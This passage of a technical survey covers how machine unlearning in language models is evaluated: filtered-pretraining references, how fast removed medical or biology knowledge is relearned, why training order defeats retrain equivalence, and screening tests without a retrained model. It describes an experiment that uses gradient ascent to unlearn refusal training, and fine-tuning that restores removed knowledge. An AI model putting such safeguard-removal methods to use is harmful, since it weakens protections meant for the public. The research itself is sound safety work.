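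It isn't clear that it would. If RMU leaves harmless text alone, the teacher would still give York a probability of 0.4, and the student would still learn about it. The answer probably differs between unlearning methods, and the published experiments don't isolate this effect.

The two sides also disagree about whether the result can be checked in advance. A developer can test an unlearned model with questions before distilling it, but can't measure a filter's effect on a model until after pretraining. Critics object that ordinary unlearning is shallow. The unlearned model, used as the teacher, may fail every question about weapons and still predict the relevant passages of the pretraining corpus well, and the student learns from those predictions. The test would then predict what the student knows no better than a classifier's accuracy on labelled documents predicts what a filtered model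 knows.

The disagreement matters less for choosing a reference than it might seem. A student distilled from an unlearned model would be a biased reference for comparing unlearning methods, because one of those methods produced its training targets. A student distilled from a retrained model would be fairer, but the developer has to retrain a model from scratch first.

### Resisting more than a filtered model does

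Filtering is not the best method if the only aim is to resist relearning. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds suppression steps to pretraining, and these slowed relearning more than filtering did. DETER takes one such step for every 50 ordinary ones, using the most medical of the removed documents, which adds about 2% to the compute. They compared it with token filtering and with RMU, which they applied to the filtered model after pretraining, using the same number of medical tokens as DETER. The table gives the millions of tokens of PubMed text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such text.

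| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression over plain filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to about 20 times in the largest, while RMU added little at any size. In the largest model, suppression raised the loss on general text by 0.01 compared with the unfiltered model, and RMU by 0.06. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much pretraining from another random start would change the numbers.

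The choice between loss and exam questions as the sign of recovery probably explains most of the gap between these budgets and the far larger ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Before any fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 nats above the unfiltered model's. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so two or three steps were enough to close the gap. (Suppression stretched this to about 51 steps.)

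But the filtered models had hardly learned any medicine by then. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and still 1.54 above it when the two models had the same loss on PubMed text. If Glarou and Jaggi had also required recovery on medical questions, their filtered models would have needed more than 0.1 million tokens, though their results don't show how many more. The breadth of medicine, compared with a narrow area of biology, may also be part of the reason.

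RMU's effect on medical questions faded almost as fast. At the same model size, RMU had raised the loss on correct answers to 5.35 above the unfiltered model's. After about four steps, when the loss on PubMed text had recovered, the gap had fallen to 1.63, close to the filtered model's 1.54.

A test of the training software also showed that a model's outputs can fail to predict how quickly it relearns. Optimisers keep running averages of past updates, and suppression can either share these averages with ordinary training or keep its own. In the 113-million-weight model, sharing them raised the loss on PubMed text by 10.99 over the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for separate averages. The shared version therefore appeared to have forgotten far more medicine, but the two versions needed similar amounts of text to relearn it, with the shared version taking 1.62 times as many tokens as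 the filtered model and the separate version 1.66 times. Almost all of the shared version's extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning.

### Too slow is also an error

A developer who publishes model weights and worries about misuse has no reason to settle for the resistance to relearning that filtering gives. But if the goal is to match a model retrained without the documents, taking 20 times as long as a filtered model to relearn the material is a mismatch, as relearning it too fast would be.

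One way to score this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets:

$$\ln\frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens or steps needed to reach a fixed level. Zero is a perfect match. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU recovered in 50 steps, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model, which gives $\ln(50/325) \approx -1.9$. For the largest model trained with suppression, the ratio is about 20 and the score is about +3.0. By this measure both are poor imitations of a retrained model.

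The suppressed model's outputs also differ from the filtered model's. Before fine-tuning, the largest model with suppression had a loss on PubMed text 8.04 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's loss was 0.21 higher. An outsider could tell from this alone that someone had trained the model against medical text.

When the differences are small, the verdict depends on which filtered model is the reference. The largest model with RMU on top of filtering needed 0.15 million tokens to relearn. That is too slow to match the document-filtered model, which needed 0.10 million, and too fast to match the token-filtered model, which needed 0.23 million. A single fine-tuning step uses 0.04 million tokens, so a comparison this close would need a finer measure of recovery and several pretraining runs of each reference.

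## Does staged training leave a single retrained model to match?

A model trained in stages has a retrained model to match, but two models trained on the same data in different orders may need different retrained models. Developers usually pretrain a language model, then fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), then train it to refuse harmful requests. Many add stages for mathematics or other skills. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and partly overwrites them, so the result depends on the order as well as the data.

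In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this prevents the unlearning methods that need the least computation from meeting the retraining standard.

### Retrain equivalence and local unlearning

Retrain equivalence is their name for the requirement that an unlearned model make nearly the same predictions as the retrained one. With $m$ test inputs $x_i$, the distance between the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and the retrained model $\theta_r$ is

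$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \rVert^2$$

and the unlearned model passes if this is no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a plain distance, unlike the one in $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning.) The definition compares one model with one other model, whereas the classical definition compares distributions over many training runs.

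An unlearning method is local if it updates the weights using gradients from the forget set alone. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO (a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model) are all local. Their compute depends on the size of the forget set, not on the trillions of tokens in the retain set. Many researchers add ordinary training on retained text to protect the model's other abilities, which makes the method non-local.

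### The same two datasets in opposite orders

The proof concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many different sets of weights fit the data equally well in such a model, so the order of training can determine which set it ends with. Training has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the weights it started with:

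$$\lVert X\theta - y \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

In a toy version, the model has one weight, which is also its prediction. A contains one example with the answer 1, and B contains one with the answer 3. Setting $\mu = 1$ makes each stage move the weight halfway from its starting point to that stage's answer. Starting from 0, training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then 1.75. Training on B and then A takes it to 1.5 and then 1.25.

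Now both models unlearn A by gradient ascent, with a step size that multiplies their distance from the answer 1 by 1.1 at every step. The gap between them grows at the same rate, from 0.5 to about 59 after 50 steps. A model retrained without A would train only on B and end at 1.5, whichever order the original had followed. The B-then-A model reaches 1.49 after seven steps. The A-then-B model starts at 1.75 and moves further from 1.5 at every step, so it would match the retrained model better without unlearning.

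The general proof follows the same lines. When one subtracts one model's gradient ascent step from the other's, the answers in the forget set cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between the two sets of weights by a fixed matrix, $I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $X_U$ holds the inputs of the $k$ forget examples. This stretches the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove that with randomly drawn data, this part is almost never zero at the start. After enough steps $t$, the distance between the two models' predictions is at least

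$$C\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $C$ depends on the initial difference and the test set, and $\rho$ is an average of how much one step stretches the difference. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $t = 50$, the growth factor is about 13,800. If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they could be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, so once the distance exceeds that, at least one of them has failed.

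The growth is much smaller in short runs. After five steps with $\rho = 0.1$ the factor is only 2.6, and the bound may not apply yet. Training order also enters the proof only through the initial difference in weights, so any other cause of different weights, such as a different random start, would have the same effect. Gradient ascent on squared error also eventually moves a single model away from any fixed target. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) documents a similar collapse in language models, which soon produced gibberish under gradient ascent. The exponential rate therefore reflects the instability of gradient ascent as much as the importance of training order.

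### Four orders of the same fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models diverge within the few steps that people use in practice. They took five pretrained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets:

- 4,000 instructions with answers
- 4,000 questions about TOFU's invented authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with worked solutions
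- 4,500 unsafe questions with answers that begin "Sorry, I cannot assist you"

The refusals were the forget set. The other three datasets always came in the order above, with the refusals first, second, third or last. The researchers then ran gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on each of the 20 fine-tuned models. One pass over the refusals takes about 35 steps at the batch size used. Unlearning refusals makes a model less safe, and the researchers did not release the resulting models.

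The table shows how far the average log probability of refusals fell after one pass of gradient ascent. The average covers the trained refusal and 20 other phrasings. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
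| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Models forgot refusals most slowly when they had learned them last, and in the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among their 15 combinations of model and method, but their table shows two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. A likely cause is that the learning rate falls towards the end of each stage and no later training disturbs the fit, so models that learn refusals last fit them better. The starting probability of refusals can't fully explain the effect, because in two of the Llama models, two training orders that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged.

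Other work suggests that the effect of timing depends on the setting. *Form and Function* (2026) finds that recent data is easier to remove when the optimiser keeps a record of recent updates, since older data has had longer to spread through that record. Chew and colleagues found that knowledge from pretraining was harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. This is consistent with the recency effect, because all four stages here came after pretraining.

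The effect of unlearning on GSM8K accuracy also differed between orders. With gradient ascent, it differed by up to 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen2.5 14B. Yu and colleagues describe these changes as losses, but their table marks higher scores as better, and Llama 2 13B has positive scores in every order, from 0.12 to 0.36. If these are gains, the model may have been refusing some mathematics problems before it unlearned refusal.

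In a smaller experiment on paraphrases, Yu and colleagues gave a Llama model 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, and taught it the three kinds of answer in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the unlearned wording became less likely. A model owner who tests for paraphrases could therefore pass an unlearning method on one model and fail it on another trained on the same 120 answers in a different order.

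A model's training history includes how facts were presented as well as the order in which it saw them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that models unlearned facts better when they had learned them from paraphrased descriptions, and that it was hard to remove one fact from a longer passage.

### Three properties that don't fit together

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties:

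- Path independence, which means that the method doesn't need to know the order of the stages
- Retrain equivalence
- Locality

They discuss two options. A developer can give up locality and use retained data, but they expect the amount needed to grow with the variety of the data. They note that researchers are already taking the other option, which is to give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearning by other measures. They say less about giving up path independence, probably because people who download a model rarely know how its developer trained it. The developer does know, and could keep the weights from the end of each stage.

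Their result does not cover methods that use retained data, methods such as SISA that change the original training to prepare for deletion, or certified procedures with more access to the model or data. Among local methods, the proof covers only gradient ascent on a linear model, and the experiments add two more methods, which is too little to establish the general claim. The two training orders produce different weights, which may contain traces of the order, and the definition allows a local method to treat them differently. Another local method might therefore bring the weights together, even though gradient ascent pushes them apart.

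### One target or several?

The argument also depends on both models having the same retrained target, which the classical definition doesn't require. That definition holds the training procedure fixed, including the order of any stages, so the retrained version of each original model goes through the same stages in the same order, without the forget set. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), which develops certified unlearning for models that learn tasks one after another, also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

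Giving each order its own target makes no difference to the main experiment. The four orders differ only in where the refusals came, so removing the refusals leaves the same sequence of instructions, invented authors and mathematics in each. All four therefore share one retrained model, apart from ordinary variation between runs, and four models that end up far apart cannot all be close to it.

Suppose one company trains on instructions and then mathematics, another does the reverse, and both must delete the same 100 instructions. Their retrained models differ, so each company has its own target, and a gap between their unlearned models may be correct. If that gap keeps growing as unlearning continues, as it does in the linear model, it will eventually exceed the fixed gap between the two targets, and at least one company's model will not match its target. This is a reason to stop early,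 since a company that stops at the right moment might still match its own target.

Yu and colleagues did not train the retrained model, so nobody knows how close the models in their experiment came to it. They write that they did not aim to find out which order ends closest to it. Five more fine-tuning runs, one for each pretrained model, would have supplied the comparison, and the four-stage runs took between about two hours and a day on four GPUs. The results are good evidence that the same unlearning method gives different outcomes on models with different training histories, but they don't show whether any of those outcomes is close to retraining.

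*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that even when each dataset has its own retrained model as the target, a method that receives only the trained model and the forget set can't always match it. Suppose a learning algorithm returns the smallest number labelled "positive". It returns 3 for a dataset with positives at 3 and 4, and also for one with positives at 3 and 9. After 3 is deleted, retraining would return 4 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must treat them alike and gets at least one wrong.

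This obstacle applies to every method that works from the model and the forget set alone. Only a model that stores more information about its training data can avoid it. In one setting, Radić and colleagues show that a learner which ordinarily stores 10 bits about its data would need to store about 1,000 bits to support exact deletion of up to 100 examples. Large language models memorise a good deal of their training data, but it remains an open question whether they memorise enough, in a usable form, to avoid the obstacle.

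Access to retained data does not guarantee success either. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied methods that alternate gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In a simplified logistic regression problem with correlated forget and retain sets, these methods moved the model away from the retrained one from the first step, like the A-then-B model in the toy example. They also tested the methods on image classifiers and compared the results with 100 retrained models. Most runs either barely changed the model or damaged it. In one of the better cases, removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

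A method that aims at an estimate of the retrained model does better. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, start from a fine-tuned model, the weights from before fine-tuning, and the retain set. They move the model part of the way back to the earlier weights and then train it briefly on the retain set. Suppose fine-tuning moved the model by 8 units due to the retain set and 2 due only to the forget set. Going halfway back leaves 4 and 1, and the extra training restores the 4 to 8. The change from 8 and 2 to 8 and 1 gives the direction towards the retrained model, which would have 8 and 0. The method then trains the fine-tuned model's predictions on the forget set in that direction. In a linear approximation, the retrained model is the only point at which the method stops changing the weights.

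On TOFU, the estimated drop in the probability of forgotten answers was 1.9 nats per token, about 80% of the true gap of 2.45. The method gives up locality and also uses one piece of training history. The test has only one fine-tuning stage and its target is a fine-tuning reference, so it doesn't show that the approach would work through several stages. Earlier weights also don't help every method. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports that standard methods usually did worse when they computed their updates on an earlier checkpoint and applied them to the final model.

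### Taking a filtered model through the later stages

A filtered model can only be a reference for a finished chat model if it went through the same later training stages in the same order. Suppose instruction tuning raises a model's score on a multiple-choice exam by 6 points because the model learns the answer format. A filtered model that stopped after pretraining would score 6 points too low as a reference, and an unlearned chat model that matched it would have lost 6 points unrelated to the filtered topic. O'Brien and colleagues' models meet this condition for their two stages, pretraining and annealing.

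The data for the later stages may also contain the topic. Instruction datasets include medicine and biology questions with correct answers, and a filtered model learns from them. The 0.1 million tokens that closed the gap in loss for Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model equal roughly 300 answers of 350 tokens each, so a few hundred on-topic answers could make a filtered model a worse reference. The developer therefore has to filter every stage. If only the last stage is filtered, the model can keep what it learned about the topic earlier. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), which proves exact removal for a particular training schedule, notes that its guarantee does not cover information already in the starting weights.

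Safety training data include questions about dangerous biology paired with refusals, which a topic filter would probably remove. The filtered model may then try to answer such questions and get them wrong, while the original model refuses. Keeping these examples would teach the filtered model to refuse, but it would also pick up some of the topic's vocabulary from the questions. For measuring knowledge, it seems better to keep the refusals that contain no facts about the topic and to compare the models on tests that a refusal cannot affect, such as the probabilities they give to each answer.

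Some stages, such as reinforcement learning, train a model on its own answers. A filtered model writes different answers from the original, so running the same procedure on both, as the classical definition requires, trains them on different text. Reusing the original model's answers would keep the text identical but could bring the removed knowledge back.

Repeating the later stages takes little compute compared with pretraining, at least at the scale of these experiments. The four stages for an 8-billion-weight model took about 48 GPU-hours, 0.3% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain a slightly smaller model. Commercial developers' later stages are much longer. Even so, a laboratory with one filtered pretrained model could run the later stages on it in several orders and get a separate reference for each.

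## Can unlearning be judged without a retrained model?

Researchers can detect many failures of unlearning without a retrained model. Confirming a success is harder, because they need to know how well a retrained model would do on the forget set. Data attribution can predict this but needs many training runs. Several other substitutes need much less compute.

### Unseen text of the same kind

One substitute for a retrained model is text that the original model was not trained on. If a developer has to delete 2,000 code files, a model retrained without them should predict those files about as well as the original model predicts other unfamiliar code. So the developer can collect some newer code, measure the original model's loss on it, and use that loss as the target for unlearning.

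Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, call this approximate retraining. They applied it to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-weight model whose developers had given them a sample of its pretraining data. The unseen text dated from 2023 or later. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. The last column gives the difference converted back into nats.

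| Forget set | Perplexity on the forget set | Perplexity on unseen text | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scientific preprints | 3.65 | 3.69 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 code files | 2.40 | 3.42 | 0.35 |
| 100 books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 0.28 |

If the preprint estimate is right, a model retrained without those 500 papers would predict them almost as well as the original does, so unlearning should change almost nothing.

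Yao and colleagues then ran seven unlearning methods, adjusting each one's learning rate until its perplexity on the forget set was close to the target. Because they tuned perplexity to match, the match is no evidence that the methods work, and other measures didn't match. On the code files, gradient ascent raised perplexity to 3.53, slightly above the target of 3.42. But the model still predicted 78.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 80.7% before unlearning and a target of 72.9%. Gradient ascent had probably made some tokens very improbable and left most of the others unchanged. A membership inference attack could also still identify the forgotten code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification, it scored 0.82 before gradient ascent and 0.74 afterwards. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) similarly reports that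 the perplexities of individual passages after gradient ascent did not resemble those of its reference model.

Nobody retrained Yi-6B to check the targets, which depend on two assumptions. The first is that removing the forget set leaves the model's general ability unchanged, which is safe for a few thousand passages out of 3 trillion tokens. The second, which is less safe, is that the unseen text is as hard to predict as the forgotten text would be for a model trained on neither. A popular code file has copies in other repositories, and a well-known book has reviews and quotations all over the web. A retrained model would still learn from those, but the corpus has no copies of a file written after it was complete. For forgotten text with copies or quotations elsewhere, the target would be too high, and a method that reached it would have forgotten too much.

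Unseen text is also the wrong substitute for a retrained model when the goal is to remove a topic. The original model does well on new biology papers because it was trained on thousands of older ones, and topic removal is supposed to undo what it learned from them.

### Correcting for the retained data

When the knowledge to be unlearned came from fine-tuning, researchers usually have the model from before the fine-tuning, which never saw the forget set. That model never saw the retain set either, so it isn't a good reference on its own. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses unseen questions to estimate how much the retain set changed the model.

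They consider only the key words in each answer, such as the author's name when the question is who wrote a book. They compare the unlearned and pretrained models' probabilities for these words, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference that TOFU uses. They then subtract the same difference measured on the unseen questions and attribute the remainder to the forget set. For example, if the difference is 0.25 on the forgotten questions and 0.15 on the unseen ones, the remainder is 0.10.

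The subtraction is approximate. The largest gap between two distributions can occur at a different point for each pair of models, so even if 0.15 is the right correction, the true difference from the fine-tuning reference could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. Miao and colleagues checked the method on TOFU against results that used the real reference. With Phi-1.5, 199 of 200 trials agreed closely, and with Llama-2-7B all did. But they tested only two kinds of model, one that had not unlearned anything and one that had never seen the forget set. These are the easiest cases to tell apart, so the check provides little evidence about how well the method works on models that have forgotten part of the material.

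They also tested six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. Every p-value was below 0.0001, compared with 0.90 or more for the fine-tuning reference. The test can't be used for pretraining data because there is no earlier model to compare with.

### Testing for dependence between outputs

Zhang and colleagues look for traces of training in the statistical dependence between a model's activations on different examples. They expect activations on training examples to be dependent, because those examples all helped shape the same weights, and activations on unseen examples to be independent.

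To test this, they split a set of images into two halves and run both through the model. They then compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in each half, $K$ and $L$ contain the pairwise similarities between image activations within each half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. They shuffle one half 200 times to get 200 values, and do the same for a set of images the model trained on and a set it never saw. If the values for the forgotten images are closer to those for the unseen images, the test counts the forgotten images as unseen.

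They tried this on classifiers that had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10. For retrained models, the independence test classified 87% to 94% of forget-set samples as unseen, depending on the layer. The figure was 83% to 84% for models that had unlearned by training on random labels, and only 3% to 4% for a method called Unroll. A membership inference attack had not distinguished any of these from the retrained models. But the random-label models still classified 98.6% of the forget set correctly, against 93.3% for the retrained models, so a model can do well on the independence test and still differ from retrained models in accuracy on the forget set.

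It isn't clear what the test measures. The paper's theoretical argument drops several terms because the two halves are independent samples, but the same reasoning would also remove the term it keeps. Shuffling one half is also the standard way to estimate HSIC when there is no dependence. The test may be measuring something other than dependence, such as how widely the activations are spread.

It also needs a large forget set. Across models and datasets, its F1 score ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 with 400 images and from 0.73 to 1.00 with 2,000. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers and an image generator but no language models.

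### Invented facts in small models

Checking an evaluation method requires a setting where a retrained model is available. Yang and Yeung (2026) built one in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, using nine open models of up to 1.7 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2 families. They ran each model with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations, or cells.

In each cell, they invented four facts for the model to forget and four for it to keep, each linking a made-up subject to a made-up object. To make the original model, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on these facts, phrased three ways each and mixed with Wikipedia text. They trained the reference the same way but left out the four facts to forget. The reference is fine-tuned rather than retrained from scratch, but that matters less than usual here because the facts did not exist when the models were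 pretrained.

Going back to the pretrained weights was not a solution, because the loss on the facts the model was meant to keep rose to 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models, which they call candidates, by running five methods at different settings. The first two were gradient ascent and NPO. The third, KL reversion, trains the original model to match the pretrained model on the forgotten facts and to keep its own outputs on everything else. The fourth subtracts from the original model a task vector, which is the change in weights caused by training on the forgotten facts alone. The fifth, used where a model's architecture allows it, switches off selected weights.

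### Familiar phrasings and new ones

Researchers often judge a candidate by its KL divergence from the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that candidates judged adequate this way still retained the forgotten facts when tested with new phrasings. On those phrasings, their average loss was 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

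Most candidate models from gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion had forgotten the target facts only in the phrasings they were trained on. The methods that edit weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings, but also damaged facts the models should have kept.

These results also weaken one of the paper's own comparisons. KL reversion and task vectors came about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO did, which Yang and Yeung interpret as evidence that good unlearning restores the model's earlier behaviour. But they measured the distance on the familiar phrasings, and KL reversion later did badly on the new ones. (Matching on new phrasings would not settle the matter either, since a model can copy a retrained model's outputs and still relearn the material much faster.)

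### How much do two retrained models differ?

For one cell in each family, Yang and Yeung trained the reference three times and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the gap between two references ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. In the median family, a gap of 0.9 nats between an unlearned model and the reference on one fact is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The percentile estimates are uncertain because each comes from only three runs.

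The original model adds noise of its own. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times from every one. For most methods, the results varied more between original models than between repeated runs from the same one. The retrained models typically varied less. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

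$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the original model and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance due to the unlearning run. If both are 4, ten runs from one original model give a variance of 4.4, while one run from each of ten original models gives 0.8. Many papers use a single original model, and more unlearning runs can't make up for that. Lanyon and colleagues saw the same problem in language models fine-tuned on TOFU, where another original model took about ten minutes to train. For pretraining data, it would mean pretraining the original model again.

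### Comparing with facts the model never learned

Yang and Yeung also designed a screening test that doesn't use the reference. It compares the forgotten facts with probe facts, which are invented in the same way but which no model has ever been trained on. For each fact, they subtract the pretrained model's loss from the candidate's:

$$\Delta = \text{loss}_{\text{candidate}} - \text{loss}_{\text{pretrained}}$$

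For example, the pretrained model might have a loss of 9 on a forgotten fact and 8 on a probe, while the candidate has losses of 6 and 7.5. The candidate's loss is 3 lower on the fact but only 0.5 lower on the probe, so it seems to have kept some knowledge of the fact. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss corrects for some facts being harder to guess than others, and the probes show how much the further training changed the model's losses in general.

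The test then ranks the changes for all the facts together, always using new phrasings, and rejects the candidate if the forgotten facts rank unusually low. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ probes, the strongest possible evidence is that every forgotten fact ranks below every probe. By chance this happens once in $\binom{m+n}{m}$ orderings, so the p-value can never be smaller than

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

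The test examines up to 20 candidates in each cell and corrects for multiple comparisons, so it cannot reject any unless at least one p-value is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. With four forgotten facts and four probes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, so the test could not reject any of the 820 candidates, however much they had retained. Reaching the threshold takes at least eight probes. With 16, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498 candidates. Adding probes takes little compute because the models are only run on them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training.

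Yang and Yeung checked the screen on held-out phrasings that they used only once. It rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. But passing the screen doesn't mean a candidate matches the reference. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were shown to be within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level, and the screen does not penalise excessive forgetting. A model built to pass tests like this can pass them without forgetting anything.

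### The reference fails the test

Yang and Yeung first combined the screen with two fixed limits. The loss on the kept facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. The second limit applied to a "round trip", in which they taught the candidate the forgotten facts again and measured its KL divergence from the original model on the kept facts and ordinary text. If unlearning had caused lasting damage, the two models would still differ. This divergence also had to be at most 0.5.

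Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed all three parts. This does not show that the unlearning methods failed, because the reference itself passed in only 1 of the 45 cells. It met the limit on kept facts in 11 cells and the round-trip limit in 7. Even the original model, which had been trained on the kept facts, met the limit on them in only 4 cells, because models this size had not memorised the facts well enough. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, mostly because the extra training changed it. Yang and Yeung would not have known that the limits were too strict without a reference to test them on.

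They then replaced the fixed limits with relative ones. A candidate now had to pass the screen, come close to the reference on the forgotten facts, and do about as well as the original model on the kept facts and the round trip. The tolerance in each family was the 90th-percentile gap between its retrained references. Under these rules, 38 candidates passed in 15 of the 45 cells, and none passed in the other 30.

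Of the 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, where the references differed most and the tolerance was therefore widest, at 2.92 nats. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82, to every family, only four candidates passed. The test is easier for families with noisier retraining, so the number of passes is a poor measure of unlearning quality. In the 15 cells, the candidates selected by the test were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on the forgotten facts, compared with 5.17 for those selected by the familiar-phrasing criterion. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the 0.80 is low partly because the test selects for closeness on this same measure.

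The recalibrated test also needs the retrained model, both for the comparison on forgotten facts and for the tolerances. Only the screen and the round trip work without a retrained model. The recalibrated test doesn't include a relearning test. All of this evidence comes from small models that had to forget four invented facts learned during a few hundred training steps, so it doesn't show how the screen would perform on a large model or on facts from pretraining.

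### Facts that a model can guess

The screen assumes that a retrained model would do as badly on the forgotten facts as on the probes. This holds for isolated invented facts but not for TOFU, where training on the other authors helps a model guess the answers about the forgotten ones. The TOFU reference for Phi-1.5 had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, while the loss on questions about never-learned facts was about 8. No reasonable candidate could reach 8, so the screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. The screen used 40 forgotten facts and 40 probes, so the number of probes does not explain the rejections.

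Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit under strong assumptions, using an argument like the one Radić and colleagues make about unlearning methods. Two training sets could lead to the same original model, candidate unlearned models and probe losses, even if the retained text hints at the forgotten fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting would differ between the two cases, but an evaluator without the reference couldn't tell them apart.

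They suggest a way to recognise the problem in advance. The evaluator puts the retained text that bears on a fact into the pretrained model's prompt, measures that model's loss on the fact, and subtracts the original model's loss. If the result is near zero, the fact can already be inferred from the retained text, and the never-learned probes are the wrong comparison. In a test with planted hints, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the original model, though it was off by 1.7 nats on average. The evaluator has to know which retained passages are relevant, which is easy with planted hints but would be difficult in a pretraining corpus.

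## How can a filtered model serve as the reference in an unlearning study?

A filtered model can serve as the reference if the researcher also has its unfiltered counterpart. The researcher applies the unlearning method to the unfiltered model, which learned the topic, and measures how closely the result matches the filtered model.

### The matched-pair design

1. Train or download the pair. The two models should have the same architecture, number of training tokens and later training stages, so that the filter is the only difference between them.
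2. Test both on the topic before unlearning anything. If the original scores 34% and the filtered model 32%, a different random start might have produced the same gap, and the pair is no use for that test.
3. Apply the unlearning method to the original model. Choose its settings on one set of questions and keep another set for the final scores, because a developer without a filtered model could not tune against one.
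4. Compare the unlearned and filtered models on the topic, on neighbouring subjects and on general ability, using phrasings that the unlearning method did not use.
5. Fine-tune both models on the same text about the topic, with the same settings, and count the steps each needs to reach a fixed score.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Test | Original | Filtered | Method A | Method B |
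|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the topic | 50% | 32% | 26% | 35% |
| Questions on neighbouring subjects | 60% | 57% | 51% | 58% |
| General knowledge | 45% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Steps to relearn the topic | – | 300 | 40 | 180 |

Method A would win on a benchmark that aims for 25%. Method B is closer to the filtered model in every row.

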